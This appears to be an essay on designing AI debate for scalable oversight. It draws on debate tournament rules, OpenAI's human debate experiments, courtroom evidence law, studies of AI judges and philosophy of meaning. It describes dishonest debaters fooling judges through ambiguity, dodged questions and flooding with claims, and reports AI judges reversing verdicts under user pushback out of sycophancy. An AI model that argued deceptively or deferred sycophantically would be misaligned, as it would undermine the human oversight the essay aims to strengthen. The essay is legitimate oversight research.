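Judges became specialists. Teams at the tournament rank the judges, and the organisers assign judges using these rankings. For elimination rounds, each team can rule out at least 20 judges. Teams can therefore avoid judges who dislike speed, which probably makes it harder for those judges to change how people debate. Becca Rothfeld, a former policy debater, recalls in The Yale Review's *For Argument's Sake* that amateurs could hardly follow the debates. Rothfeld loved the debates for the formal relations between the arguments.

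### Public Forum and its lay judges

In 2002, the National Forensic League, now the National Speech & Debate Association, created an event that became Public Forum. Roberts (2002), in *NFL's New Debate Division*, reported that only about 600 of the league's roughly 1,700 charter schools did policy debate and that the number was falling. According to the announcement, quoted in Peters (2003), the existing kinds of debate were "filled with code-words that ordinary people do not understand".

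The new event had shorter speeches and judges from outside debate. Each team speaks for 13 minutes in total, half as long as in high-school policy debate, and neither side may offer a detailed plan. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot* calls for arguments that are clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge" and bars new arguments in the final speeches.

Copeland (2002) defended the change by distinguishing policy debate, which was about processing information, from debate before the public. Henson (2002), a college debater and high-school coach, objected that the event excluded the people who knew most about judging.

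Lay judges make it risky to speak too fast to follow, but they bring back some of the influences the flow was meant to remove. DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on*, a review of ballots by a debate-training site, found that lay judges generally decide on the overall truth of the proposition, speaking skill or debating skill. It advises debaters to work on all three. A judge who votes on truth may just be voting for what they already believed, so this standard may be less suitable for AI debate than it sounds. Fast speaking may also persist. In *A Stand Against Spreading in Debate*, an undated essay, a student describes a Public Forum round in which the opponents spoke too fast to understand.

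Some organisers restrict delivery directly. The rules for one-on-one college debate in the University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* encourage judges to warn a debater who speaks too fast. If the debater doesn't slow down, judges should give them the loss even if they would otherwise have won. This probably slows debaters down, but it also means that presentation can decide the verdict.

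### OpenAI's debates about physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI used people to test rules for AI debate. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about tricky physics problems that require little mathematics. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The correct answer is that the level stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

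At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters in whatever form they liked. This format didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a different one. When an honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had an uneven density, the opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections still needed an answer.

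The researchers responded with recursion, which narrows the debate to one disputed claim at a time:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they face.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
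5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides the whole debate mainly on the last round.

To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

They also had both sides write simultaneously and make a positive case. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could set the terms of the discussion by breaking the problem down misleadingly, using claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they presented their own. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had warned about imbalances between attack and defence, a known problem in policy debate.

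### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Recursion made a different trick more useful. A dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two meanings. With one meaning, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and with the other, it implies Y but is false. The debater waits to see which step the opponent attacks and then chooses the meaning that makes that step correct.

One physics debate was about an iceberg in a tub of water, with air escaping from a bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower, so it would displace more water and the tub would overflow. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. More of the ice does end up under water, but that doesn't raise the water level. The level would rise if the ice and the trapped air together displaced more water, but they don't. The honest debater could explain the switch between the two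 senses, but this used up much of the character limit, and judges often found the explanation hard to follow.

To fix this, the researchers let debaters cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent. In a variant of an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, both smaller claims are true, but they count 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left.

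A copy of the debater, made right after it wrote the claim, answers the opponent's question, so the copy has no information about which step the opponent will attack. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If the answers conflict, the opponent can quote the contradiction, and if they agree, the debater has committed to one meaning and the opponent can attack the step that fails under it.

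This differs from cross-examination at a tournament, where the person answering has heard the whole debate and can adapt. Tournament questions can still force some commitment. Cheshier, for example, suggests quoting an opponent's phrase "turn 1AC Smith" and asking what it meant.

A language model is easy to copy, since the copy only has to answer from the transcript as it stood at the time. With human debaters, the researchers allowed the debate to be replayed from the point where an answer had changed, which relied on good faith. They also proposed teams of two, in which the partner who hadn't seen the later rounds would answer separately, but they hadn't tested this.

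Cross-examination has some theoretical support. With debaters of unlimited ability, it extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The practical support is weaker. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples, but most of these came from debates among the researchers and their contractors.

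They also worried that a dishonest debater could still win by making an argument too long or confusing for anyone to find the flaw. Another worry was that training might never stabilize, because cross-examination rewards a debater for coordinating with its own copies while being unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. A commenter proposed that a debater should lose if its partner answered a yes-or-no question differently, then noticed that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree.

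### Limits on expression and rules that force commitment

Each of these rules removed one advantage and made another more valuable. Time limits rewarded speed, lay judges rewarded polished speaking, and recursion rewarded ambiguous claims. A word limit or a style guide would probably have the same kind of effect in AI debates.

Some rules, such as time limits, character limits and warnings about speed, restrict expression. They are easy to enforce, but they don't make a bad argument easier to refute, and can make it harder to refute. OpenAI's debaters struggled to define a concept precisely in 250 characters, which helped whichever debater was relying on vagueness.

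Other rules force debaters to commit themselves by citing a source, answering a question about what they meant, or making an argument early enough for the opponent to reply. These rules seem to have held up better. Debaters have found ways around the evidence rules, such as skipping words while reading, but organisers could define and ban those tricks without changing how people debate. This judgement rests only on rulebooks, recollections and a small experiment, since nobody has compared the two kinds of rule directly.

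The rule about dropped arguments also forces a commitment, and debaters exploited it more than any other rule. It treats debaters as conceding any argument they don't answer, so an opponent can get more concessions by making more arguments. Opponents can't exploit the other rules this way because those rules commit debaters only to their own statements.

OpenAI's rules had a similar weakness. When a debate ended with every objection conceded, the researchers told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any of those objections. Barnes and colleagues doubted this assumption, because debaters concede for tactical reasons. An honest debater should challenge an objection only if they are more likely to win on that point than with it conceded. A concession may therefore just mean that the point was hard to explain.

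A written word limit makes speaking speed irrelevant, but debaters can still make many poorly supported arguments. A 150-word turn can hold ten claims of 15 words each, and refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it. If the judge penalizes debaters for leaving claims unanswered, designers could limit the number of claims as well as the number of words, as OpenAI did for each side's main argument.

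### How AI judges score debate speeches

An AI judge can reread a transcript and doesn't need to take notes, but it still has to recognise a good argument. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automatic systems, some of which assembled arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

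Some of the larger models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Size and general ability weren't enough to ensure good results, since OpenAI's o3 also did fairly badly. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked to explain their scores.

The stronger AI judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B and people both gave the experts' speeches about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. A judge like this might be suitable for choosing the better of two speeches, but designers couldn't treat its scores as equivalent to a person's.

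Agreement with human raters also doesn't show that a judge can resist rhetoric. The raters assessed whether a speech was good, which can include its style, and the topics had no known right answers. Each speech was assessed separately, so the test didn't cover whether a judge notices when a debater dodges an objection.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. All five AI judges they used, each the best of its model family, rated these above the human experts' speeches. In one judge's explanations, the most common reasons for praise were clarity and coherence. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they are more persuasive than the experts' or only better suited to AI judges.

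## Courtroom limits on advocacy and evidence

At a debate tournament, judges hear everything the debaters say and then decide what to count. In a jury trial, when lawyers dispute a piece of evidence, a judge usually examines it first, and if the judge excludes it, the jurors should never learn of it.

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle approves of courts that forbid speaking outside the subject, as the Areopagus in Athens did. He writes that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before using it. American courts are more permissive and allow lawyers some appeal to emotion, but the trial judge has several ways to stop them when they go too far.

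### The federal rules as restricted formats

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in US federal courts, and most states model their rules on them. Five of the federal rules have fairly direct equivalents in AI debate. So do the limits on closing argument, which come mostly from court decisions and lawyers' professional rules.

| Rule | What it keeps out or controls | Possible equivalent in AI debate |
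|---|---|---|
| 403 | Relevant evidence that would mislead or prejudice jurors far more than it would help them | Delete a passage that sways the judge far more than it informs |
| 611 | Harassment of witnesses, wasted time, and most leading questions to a lawyer's own witness | A moderator sets the order of turns and makes debaters answer questions |
| 107 | Charts, models and animations that mislead more than they explain | Allow an analogy during the debate but remove it before the verdict |
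| 702 | Expert opinions without enough data or a reliable method | Admit a technical claim only with the data and method behind it |
| 105 | Use of evidence for a purpose the court didn't admit it for | Attach a note saying what a passage does and doesn't support |
| Limits on closing argument | Facts not in evidence, lawyers' personal opinions of witnesses, pleas to decide from sympathy or anger | In the last turn, allow only earlier material, with no pleading or vouching |

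The trial judge applies all of these, often after the other side objects. Under Rule 105, though, the judge only gives an instruction, and the jurors have to carry it out.

*Rule 403* lets a judge exclude relevant evidence only if dangers such as unfair prejudice "substantially" outweigh its value, so in doubtful cases the jury hears it. The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as a tendency to make people decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. In its note, printed in the *2013 US Code*, the committee tells judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would solve the problem and whether the lawyer could prove the same point another way.

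In the debate about the village well, for example, the side calling the water unsafe might describe at length how nitrate made a baby in another village ill. The story is relevant because it shows that nitrate can harm infants, but one plain sentence would establish that, and the other details are not evidence about this well. A gatekeeper applying Rule 403 could delete the story and let the debater submit the sentence instead.

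Rule 611 would have helped in OpenAI's physics debates, where dishonest debaters answered questions with more questions. Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, treats illustrative aids as help with understanding, not as evidence. Jurors normally can't take these aids into deliberations.

Rule 702 would be the hardest to copy. The party that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. In the debates that scalable oversight is meant for, almost every important claim is an expert opinion. Whoever applied the rule would have to assess methods they may not understand, and a trusted paraphraser has the same problem.

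### Telling jurors to disregard what they have heard

When a witness blurts out something the jury shouldn't hear, the judge can give what Sklansky, writing in the Stanford Law Review, calls an "instruction to disregard". A limiting instruction under Rule 105 instead lets jurors use the evidence for one purpose but not another.

Courts generally presume that these instructions work, but some judges have doubted it. In 1932, Learned Hand described following a limiting instruction as a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anyone else.

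The research mostly supports Hand. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply more when the judge gives a reason. The size of the effect varies a lot, and *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) cites a meta-analysis with estimates from small to large.

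Telling jurors to ignore evidence can also backfire. In research from the 1950s that Sandberg and colleagues describe, mock jurors awarded more money when the judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance than when nobody objected to the mention of it. One explanation is that trying not to think about something keeps it in mind, especially for someone busy following a trial. Another is that people resist being told what they may consider.

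The reason given for ignoring evidence also seems to matter. In another study they review, mock jurors convicted less often when told that a wiretap recording was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. This is mildly encouraging for debate, where designers can tell a judge to ignore a confident tone because it is an unreliable guide to who is right.

Sandberg and colleagues then tested a more elaborate remedy. In their second experiment, 624 people read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Some also learned that he had an old conviction, which the rules of evidence exclude. They received either no instruction, an instruction to disregard it, or that instruction with four additions:

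- They promised at the start to ignore any inadmissible evidence.
- They wrote advice to help future jurors do the same.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than new ones.
- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.

The instruction alone made no significant difference, but neither did the conviction, so there was little effect for the instruction to remove. With the four additions, the odds of a guilty verdict were about a third lower than with the instruction alone. That result is only just significant in a one-tailed test (p = .049), and a comparison of all the groups together found no significant differences (p = .37).

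Jurors who received the full package also convicted less often than those who never heard about the conviction. Unless this was chance, the package probably made them more lenient instead of helping them disregard the conviction. Small AI judges trained to resist rhetoric overcorrected in a similar way, marking down answers with the suspect features.

Limiting instructions are even harder to follow. Courts may let jurors use a defendant's criminal record to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not to infer guilt. Crump (2019) argues in *Does Impeachment by Conviction Create Undue Prejudice?* that nobody can disbelieve a defendant without that affecting their view of the defendant's guilt. Crump's subjects most often said that the instruction made them less sure of what they were doing. A debate judge would face the same difficulty if told to use a debater's false quotation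 only to decide whether to trust that debater's other quotations.

Rebecca Helm, who studies juries at the University of Exeter, has proposed directions that explain to jurors how to weigh testimony, for instance by telling them what research has found about memory. Unlike an instruction to disregard something, such a direction gives jurors guidance they can apply. The equivalent for a debate judge would be a note on which signs of accuracy to check, such as whether a debater answered the opponent's main objection.

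### When the person who excludes evidence also decides

In a trial without a jury, the judge rules on which evidence is admissible and then decides the case, so the judge has already seen any evidence the ruling excluded. Appeal courts usually presume that judges can ignore it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested that presumption on sitting judges at five professional conferences.

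The judges read short written cases. Some versions included inadmissible information and others left it out. In most of the cases, the judges who saw the information first had to rule on whether it was admissible. The table covers only those who ruled that it wasn't, except for the settlement demands, where the materials simply reminded judges that the law excludes them, and the search, where judges had to decide whether the police had probable cause:

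| Inadmissible information | Decision | Judges who hadn't seen it | Judges who had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to a lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
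| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search found | Found probable cause | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The information significantly affected five of the eight decisions. The effect of the old fraud convictions was borderline (p = .075), and the remaining two differences were small enough to be due to chance. Wistrich and colleagues are cautious about explaining why judges did better in those two cases. One possibility they raise is that higher courts are more likely to review such decisions.

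The samples were also too small to rule out moderate effects. In the robbery case, the 95% interval for the confession's effect on the conviction rate ran from a 12-point decrease to an 18-point increase. The table also leaves out judges who admitted the information, so the groups in some rows aren't perfectly matched.

Most of this evidence concerns information that helps to find the truth. The plaintiff, for example, admitted that the promise at the centre of the lawsuit had never been made. The law excludes that admission to protect conversations between lawyers and clients, but a judge who can't forget it is at least being influenced by something relevant. Rhetoric might be easier to set aside because it is less useful for finding the truth. The settlement demands are the closest of these cases to rhetoric, since a lawyer may have chosen the number for effect, yet they changed the average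 award by a factor of more than two in either direction.

### Who would filter an AI debate

A debate judge who reads a passage, rules it out and then gives a verdict faces the same problem as these judges. If the debate judge is a language model, designers can avoid this by having one copy rule on the passage and a fresh copy give the verdict from a transcript that omits the passage. As with neutral rewriting, the opponent has to work from the same text as the judge.

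Using a copy of the judge solves only the problem of memory. A passage that fools the judge by seeming informative will probably fool the copy too. The gatekeeper should therefore be a different model or a person, as impartial as the trusted paraphraser. It can do less damage than a paraphraser if it can only delete passages, because it can't reverse a sentence's meaning through careless rewording. But it also can't repair a sentence that mixes evidence with exaggeration, and deleting a qualification would still change the argument.

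The gatekeeper could wait for objections, as trial judges often do. The opponent would then have to find misleading passages, though it would also object to good ones. Limiting each side to two or three objections would discourage frivolous ones, since each would leave fewer for real problems.

Appeals are only a weak check on the judges who decide what evidence to admit. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990 in which appeal courts reversed just 30 verdicts because of errors about evidence, 16 for wrongly admitting it and 14 for wrongly excluding it. Federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year at the time.

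AI designers could check much more thoroughly, because they can run the same debate with and without the vivid material. Suppose that on questions with known answers, the judge is right 70% of the time when the transcripts include vivid stories like the one about the sick baby, and 76% when the gatekeeper replaces them with plain statements. The stories would then do more harm than good for that judge. A trial court has to guess at this balance when it applies Rule 403. Designers would need to repeat the test as training changes the debaters.

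### The emotion and detail that courts allow

Courts exclude some evidence that could unfairly sway a jury, but not everything that moves jurors. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the defendant was charged with possessing a gun after an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction so that the jury wouldn't learn it was for assault, but the prosecution refused. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have made the prosecution accept the admission, because it only needed to show that he had a conviction of the relevant kind, and naming the crime could lead jurors to convict him for being violent.

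But in the same opinion, the Court defended the prosecution's usual right to prove events with concrete evidence instead of accepting a bare admission. Witnesses and objects can support several conclusions at once, and jurors may expect to see them. "A syllogism is not a story," it wrote. A narrative can also help people understand how the evidence fits together.

Emotional details are sometimes evidence. In one of the cases Wistrich and colleagues used, a 31-year-old teacher lost an arm after being hit by a truck and could no longer play catch with his son. The detail about his son is likely to make a reader sympathetic, but it also describes part of the loss the court has to value, so a neutral summary such as "reduced recreational capacity" would leave the judge less informed.

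This suggests a more selective standard for AI debate than a ban on vivid language. A gatekeeper could keep a vivid detail unless a plainer statement would help a careful reader answer the question just as well. In the debate about the well, the gatekeeper would remove the mention of the sick baby from another village but keep a description of villagers who fell ill after drinking the water.

AI judges may respond to emotional statements in ways that advocates can't easily predict. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play individual jurors who read about a case and then read a speech by the defendant. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, and the speeches could help or hurt the defendant. The jurors didn't deliberate, so the experiment can't show whether discussion would have corrected these effects.

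### Simulated appeals with AI advocates and judges

In June 2026, news reports described simulated trials in which AI judges favoured the stronger advocate (e.g. *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, The Irish Times, 2026). The trials come from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), a study by a legal scholar and a computer scientist in Ireland.

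The experiment used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. A judge model then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and picked a winner. There were 24,000 trials across 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

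Because each advocate was assigned to sides at random, a judge that ignored the arguments should side with each about half the time. For two advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

p is the amount by which the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds 50%, so it is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials. The average p over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge. The widely reported figure that the stronger advocate wins 58% to 71% of the time comes from these averages, although the highest average in the results table corresponds to 70%. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of trials.

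The lowest averages are slightly inflated. The formula gives the same result whichever advocate is ahead, and each pair had only about 100 trials, so a judge that picked winners at random would still average about 0.04. This effect is far too small to explain the higher averages.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a judge is independent, because a judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones will also score low. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it reversed its earlier conclusion 82% of the time when Suttle and Lillis showed it a single opposing argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget did so only 7% of the time, so its resistance to advocates probably did reflect its own assessment of the cases.

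With the larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision in 11% of these tests, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Debate designers who ask an AI judge for a verdict after every round might therefore do better to hide its earlier verdicts from it.

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Part of this is randomness, since the judges didn't always give the same answer to the same case even with no arguments to read.

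The stronger advocates may have won because they made better legal points or because they wrote more persuasively. To separate the two, the researchers had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. It won 56% to 68% of the time when the advocate was GPT-4o, the weakest, and 51% to 59% when it was GPT-5.1. So legal content mattered somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original gap came from style.

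Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, though the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates thought unimportant. However, the graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard of comparison.

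Under the 300-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 separate arguments, and the other advocates averaged between 3.5 and 3.8. As judges, all four set-ups of the open Qwen models favoured the advocate with more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one with fewer. A cap on the number of claims would therefore help different debaters depending on the judge.

The set-up differs from debate in two ways. The advocates never replied to each other, so nobody could point out a weak but well-written argument. The cases also had no agreed right answer, and siding with the better advocate isn't clearly a mistake if that advocate gave better reasons. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article for Irish lawyers, adds that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in similar situations, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

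## Can an argument's content be separated from its presentation?

The simulated appeals left open how much of the stronger advocates' success came from better legal points and how much from better writing. A larger experiment could narrow that down, but only if the points and the writing are separate things. Neutral rewriting, style adjustment and instructions to ignore rhetoric all assume that they are. The assumption has three parts:

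- Sharing: an argument has a content that several different texts can express.
- Identification: a rewriter can find that content in one text and express it in another.
- Sufficiency: the judge's proper verdict depends on that content alone.

If all of this holds, there is a rewriting T that changes only an argument's presentation, someone can carry it out, and a judge whose verdict changes when T is applied has made a mistake. Philosophers have argued about each of these three claims, mostly without debates in mind.

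### Can two texts have the same content?

In *Sense and Reference* (1948, first published in German in 1892), the logician Gottlob Frege uses "thought" to mean what a declarative sentence expresses. The thought is what is true or false, and any number of people can grasp the same one. A translator should preserve it and may change only the "coloring and shading" that eloquence adds. Frege's *Der Gedanke* (1918) gives examples. Replacing "horse" with "steed" or "nag" doesn't change the thought, and neither does replacing "and" with "but". A speaker who uses "but" hints at a contrast, but the sentence isn't false if there is none.

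But two sentences can state the same fact about the same object and still express different thoughts in Frege's sense. The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, but someone who doesn't know this could believe a sentence about one and doubt the same sentence about the other. In the debate about the village well, "the March samples" and "the samples the owner paid for" might refer to the same twelve samples, but a rewriter who swapped one description for the other would change the argument.

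Formal proof is the clearest case of different presentations sharing the same content. Someone can rename every variable in a Lean proof and delete every comment, and the software will still accept it. Some philosophers hoped to put all of science into an ideal language of this kind. P. F. Strawson replied that ordinary language "has no exact logic" (quoted in Neale, 1992, *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*). To formalise the argument about the well, someone would have to define "safe", and the debaters may disagree about the definition.

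Frege also held that "this cur howled all night" expresses the same thought as "this dog howled all night". Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, points to the difficulty that a person can apparently believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are. If so, two texts that are true in exactly the same circumstances can still leave a judge with different beliefs. This makes it doubtful that a sentence with a loaded word expresses the same thought as its neutral version, but it gives no reason to doubt that a sentence keeps its content when a program removes the bold type.

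### Can a rewriter identify it?

*Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* reprints a 1906 note that contains a possible test. Two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts either one must immediately accept the other, and anything else in their content is colouring.

"Must" in this test has to refer to what a reader who fully understood both sentences would be committed to. If it predicted how actual readers respond, the test would be useless for debate. Any judge who accepted the plain version of an argument and rejected the ornate one would prove that the two versions differed in content, so no judge could ever count as biased. The rewriter also needs to understand both sentences fully, and a weak paraphraser often doesn't.

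Even a rewriter who understands every word may not know what the debater has asserted. Frege gives the example of a sentence saying that Napoleon, "who recognized the danger to his right flank", personally led his guards in an attack. Readers will assume that the danger was Napoleon's reason. Frege thinks most people would say the sentence would not be false if Napoleon had made the decision before noticing the danger. If they are right, the sentence only suggests the reason and does not assert it.

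A debater could write, "The inspector, who had accepted a gift from the owner, approved the well." This implies that the gift influenced the approval but doesn't say so. If the rewriter lists the gift and the approval as separate facts, the implied accusation may disappear. If it adds "because", the rewritten argument explicitly makes an accusation that the debater only implied.

Grice (1975) explains in *Logic and Conversation* how a speaker can suggest something without saying it. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving enough information, having evidence, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an unstated meaning that would explain it. Grice calls that meaning an implicature.

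Rewriting affects two of Grice's examples differently. In one, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising his English and attendance, which implies that he is no good at philosophy. Rewording the letter wouldn't remove that implication, because it comes from what the letter leaves out. In the other, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. Changing this to "sang the song", to follow a style guide that requires short, everyday words, would remove the criticism.

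Order can carry an implicature too, since one of Grice's rules for clarity is "Be orderly". "Three villagers drank from the well and fell ill" is logically equivalent to "three villagers fell ill and drank from the well", but only the first suggests that the water made them ill. Emphasis can have a similar effect, although Frege thought that stressing a word merely helps the listener follow. For example, "the *March* samples were below the limit" suggests that samples from other months weren't. Removing the italics might remove a baseless insinuation or an honest debater's main point.

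The rewriter could try to spell out each implicature, but Grice notes that the list of things the speaker could have meant may be open-ended. Since speakers can cancel an implicature by adding that they don't mean it, it would be safer to ask the debater either to assert the suggested claim or to disown it. An asserted claim goes into the text, where the opponent can attack it. This takes extra time, and a dishonest debater may leave in some insinuations that the rewriter doesn't notice.

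### What a paraphrase does to a metaphor

Suppose a debater calls the twelfth water sample the canary in the coal mine, and the rewriter changes this to "the twelfth sample is an early warning". Donald Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, holds that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean, so the debater's sentence is false because a water sample isn't a canary. He accepts that further words can bring out a metaphor's point, but says it can't be paraphrased because "there is nothing there to paraphrase". On this view, the rewriter has added a claim that wasn't in the debater's sentence.

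Elisabeth Camp disagrees. *Metaphor and That Certain 'Je Ne Sais Quoi'* (2006) replies to philosophers who think metaphor is beyond paraphrase. In Camp's summary, it concludes that metaphors do nothing different in kind from what literal speech can do. *Showing, Telling and Seeing* (2008) accepts that metaphors also give the reader a perspective, but argues that speakers use them to make claims. If so, a rewriter who deleted the canary metaphor without paraphrasing it would delete part of the argument.

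The disagreement matters less for debate than it might seem, because the debater can explain what a metaphor was meant to convey. Hills (2008) argues in *Problems of Paraphrase* that many metaphors can be paraphrased without violating the spirit in which the speaker offered them. A debate format could require the debater to state the literal claim and let the opponent attack it. The judge would lose any vividness the metaphor added, which may be what the designer wants.

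### Should the verdict depend on content alone?

Framing effects are good evidence that an argument's content should be separated from its presentation. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first group was told that under one programme "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the second group was told that under the same programme "400 people will die", only 22% chose it. The two descriptions are equivalent, so it is hard to see what could justify choosing differently.

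One possible justification is that some people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they did, the two groups weren't considering quite the same options. A rewriter can prevent this by giving both figures, as in "eleven samples were below the limit and one was above it".

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca raise a more general difficulty. They hold that all argument addresses an audience and has to start from something the audience already accepts. A debater who reports that water contains 62 milligrams of nitrate per litre has shown a chemist that it exceeds the limit, but a villager also needs to know that the limit is 50. A judge who accepts only the longer version is responding to the added fact, not to style.

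Designers can allow for this by counting as content whatever a given judge needs in order to follow the argument. But the sentence about the limit is then padding for any judge who can follow the argument without it, so no single style guide will be neutral for every judge.

Readers can also sometimes reasonably treat presentation as evidence. A careful explanation may show that its author has checked the details, and a reader who can't check them has reason to take that into account. Training weakens this reason, because if sounding careful wins debates, debaters will learn to do it whether or not they have checked anything. Grice's listeners also assume that speakers are cooperating, which is a poor assumption about a debater rewarded only for winning. Sufficiency is therefore more plausible for trained debaters than for ordinary conversation.

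### Six hard cases

A hedge such as "probably" is usually part of an argument's content. If rain turns out not to have been the cause, "Rain caused the high result" is false, but "Rain probably caused the high result" may still be a fair statement of the evidence. Polite phrasing is different, because "I would respectfully suggest that rain caused it" is no weaker a claim than "Rain caused it". Designers who want to keep hedges need a rewriter that can tell doubt from politeness, and they have to accept that some debaters will hedge everything to make their claims harder to refute.

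The value of a debater's stated confidence depends on whether anyone tracks its accuracy. "The evidence makes this 90% likely" is a claim about the evidence, which the opponent can dispute, but "I am 90% sure" is a claim about the debater, which the opponent usually has no means of disputing. If the debater has a record, and only 60 of the last 100 claims it was 90% sure of were true, the judge should discount the next one. Without a record, the number only displays confidence, and saying "I am certain" may even make listeners suspicious, as Grice points out. Designers who keep such numbers in the debate therefore need to score them.

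The order of evidence can be part of an argument's content, because it may be the only sign of what happened first. It becomes presentation once the text gives the dates and shows which claims depend on which. Designers who treat order as presentation have to choose an order themselves, because every text has one. They could put events in chronological order, or have an AI judge read the evidence in several random orders and average its verdicts.

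Content is harder to separate from presentation in an analogy. Suppose one debater argues that a village well is safe because the only bad sample followed heavy rain, and the other replies that a roof that leaks only when it rains is still a leaky roof. A rewriter might replace this reply with the principle that a fault is still a fault if it appears only under common conditions. But the roof was the reason to believe the principle, so the rewrite keeps the conclusion and drops its support. An analogy like this is part of the argument's content, so the courtroom rule that takes illustrative aids away before the jury deliberates would be a bad model for handling it. Designers who allow analogies also allow some vivid writing, but they can require the debater to say which features the two cases share. The opponent can then object that nobody has a spare roof for wet days, while the villagers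 might have another source of water.

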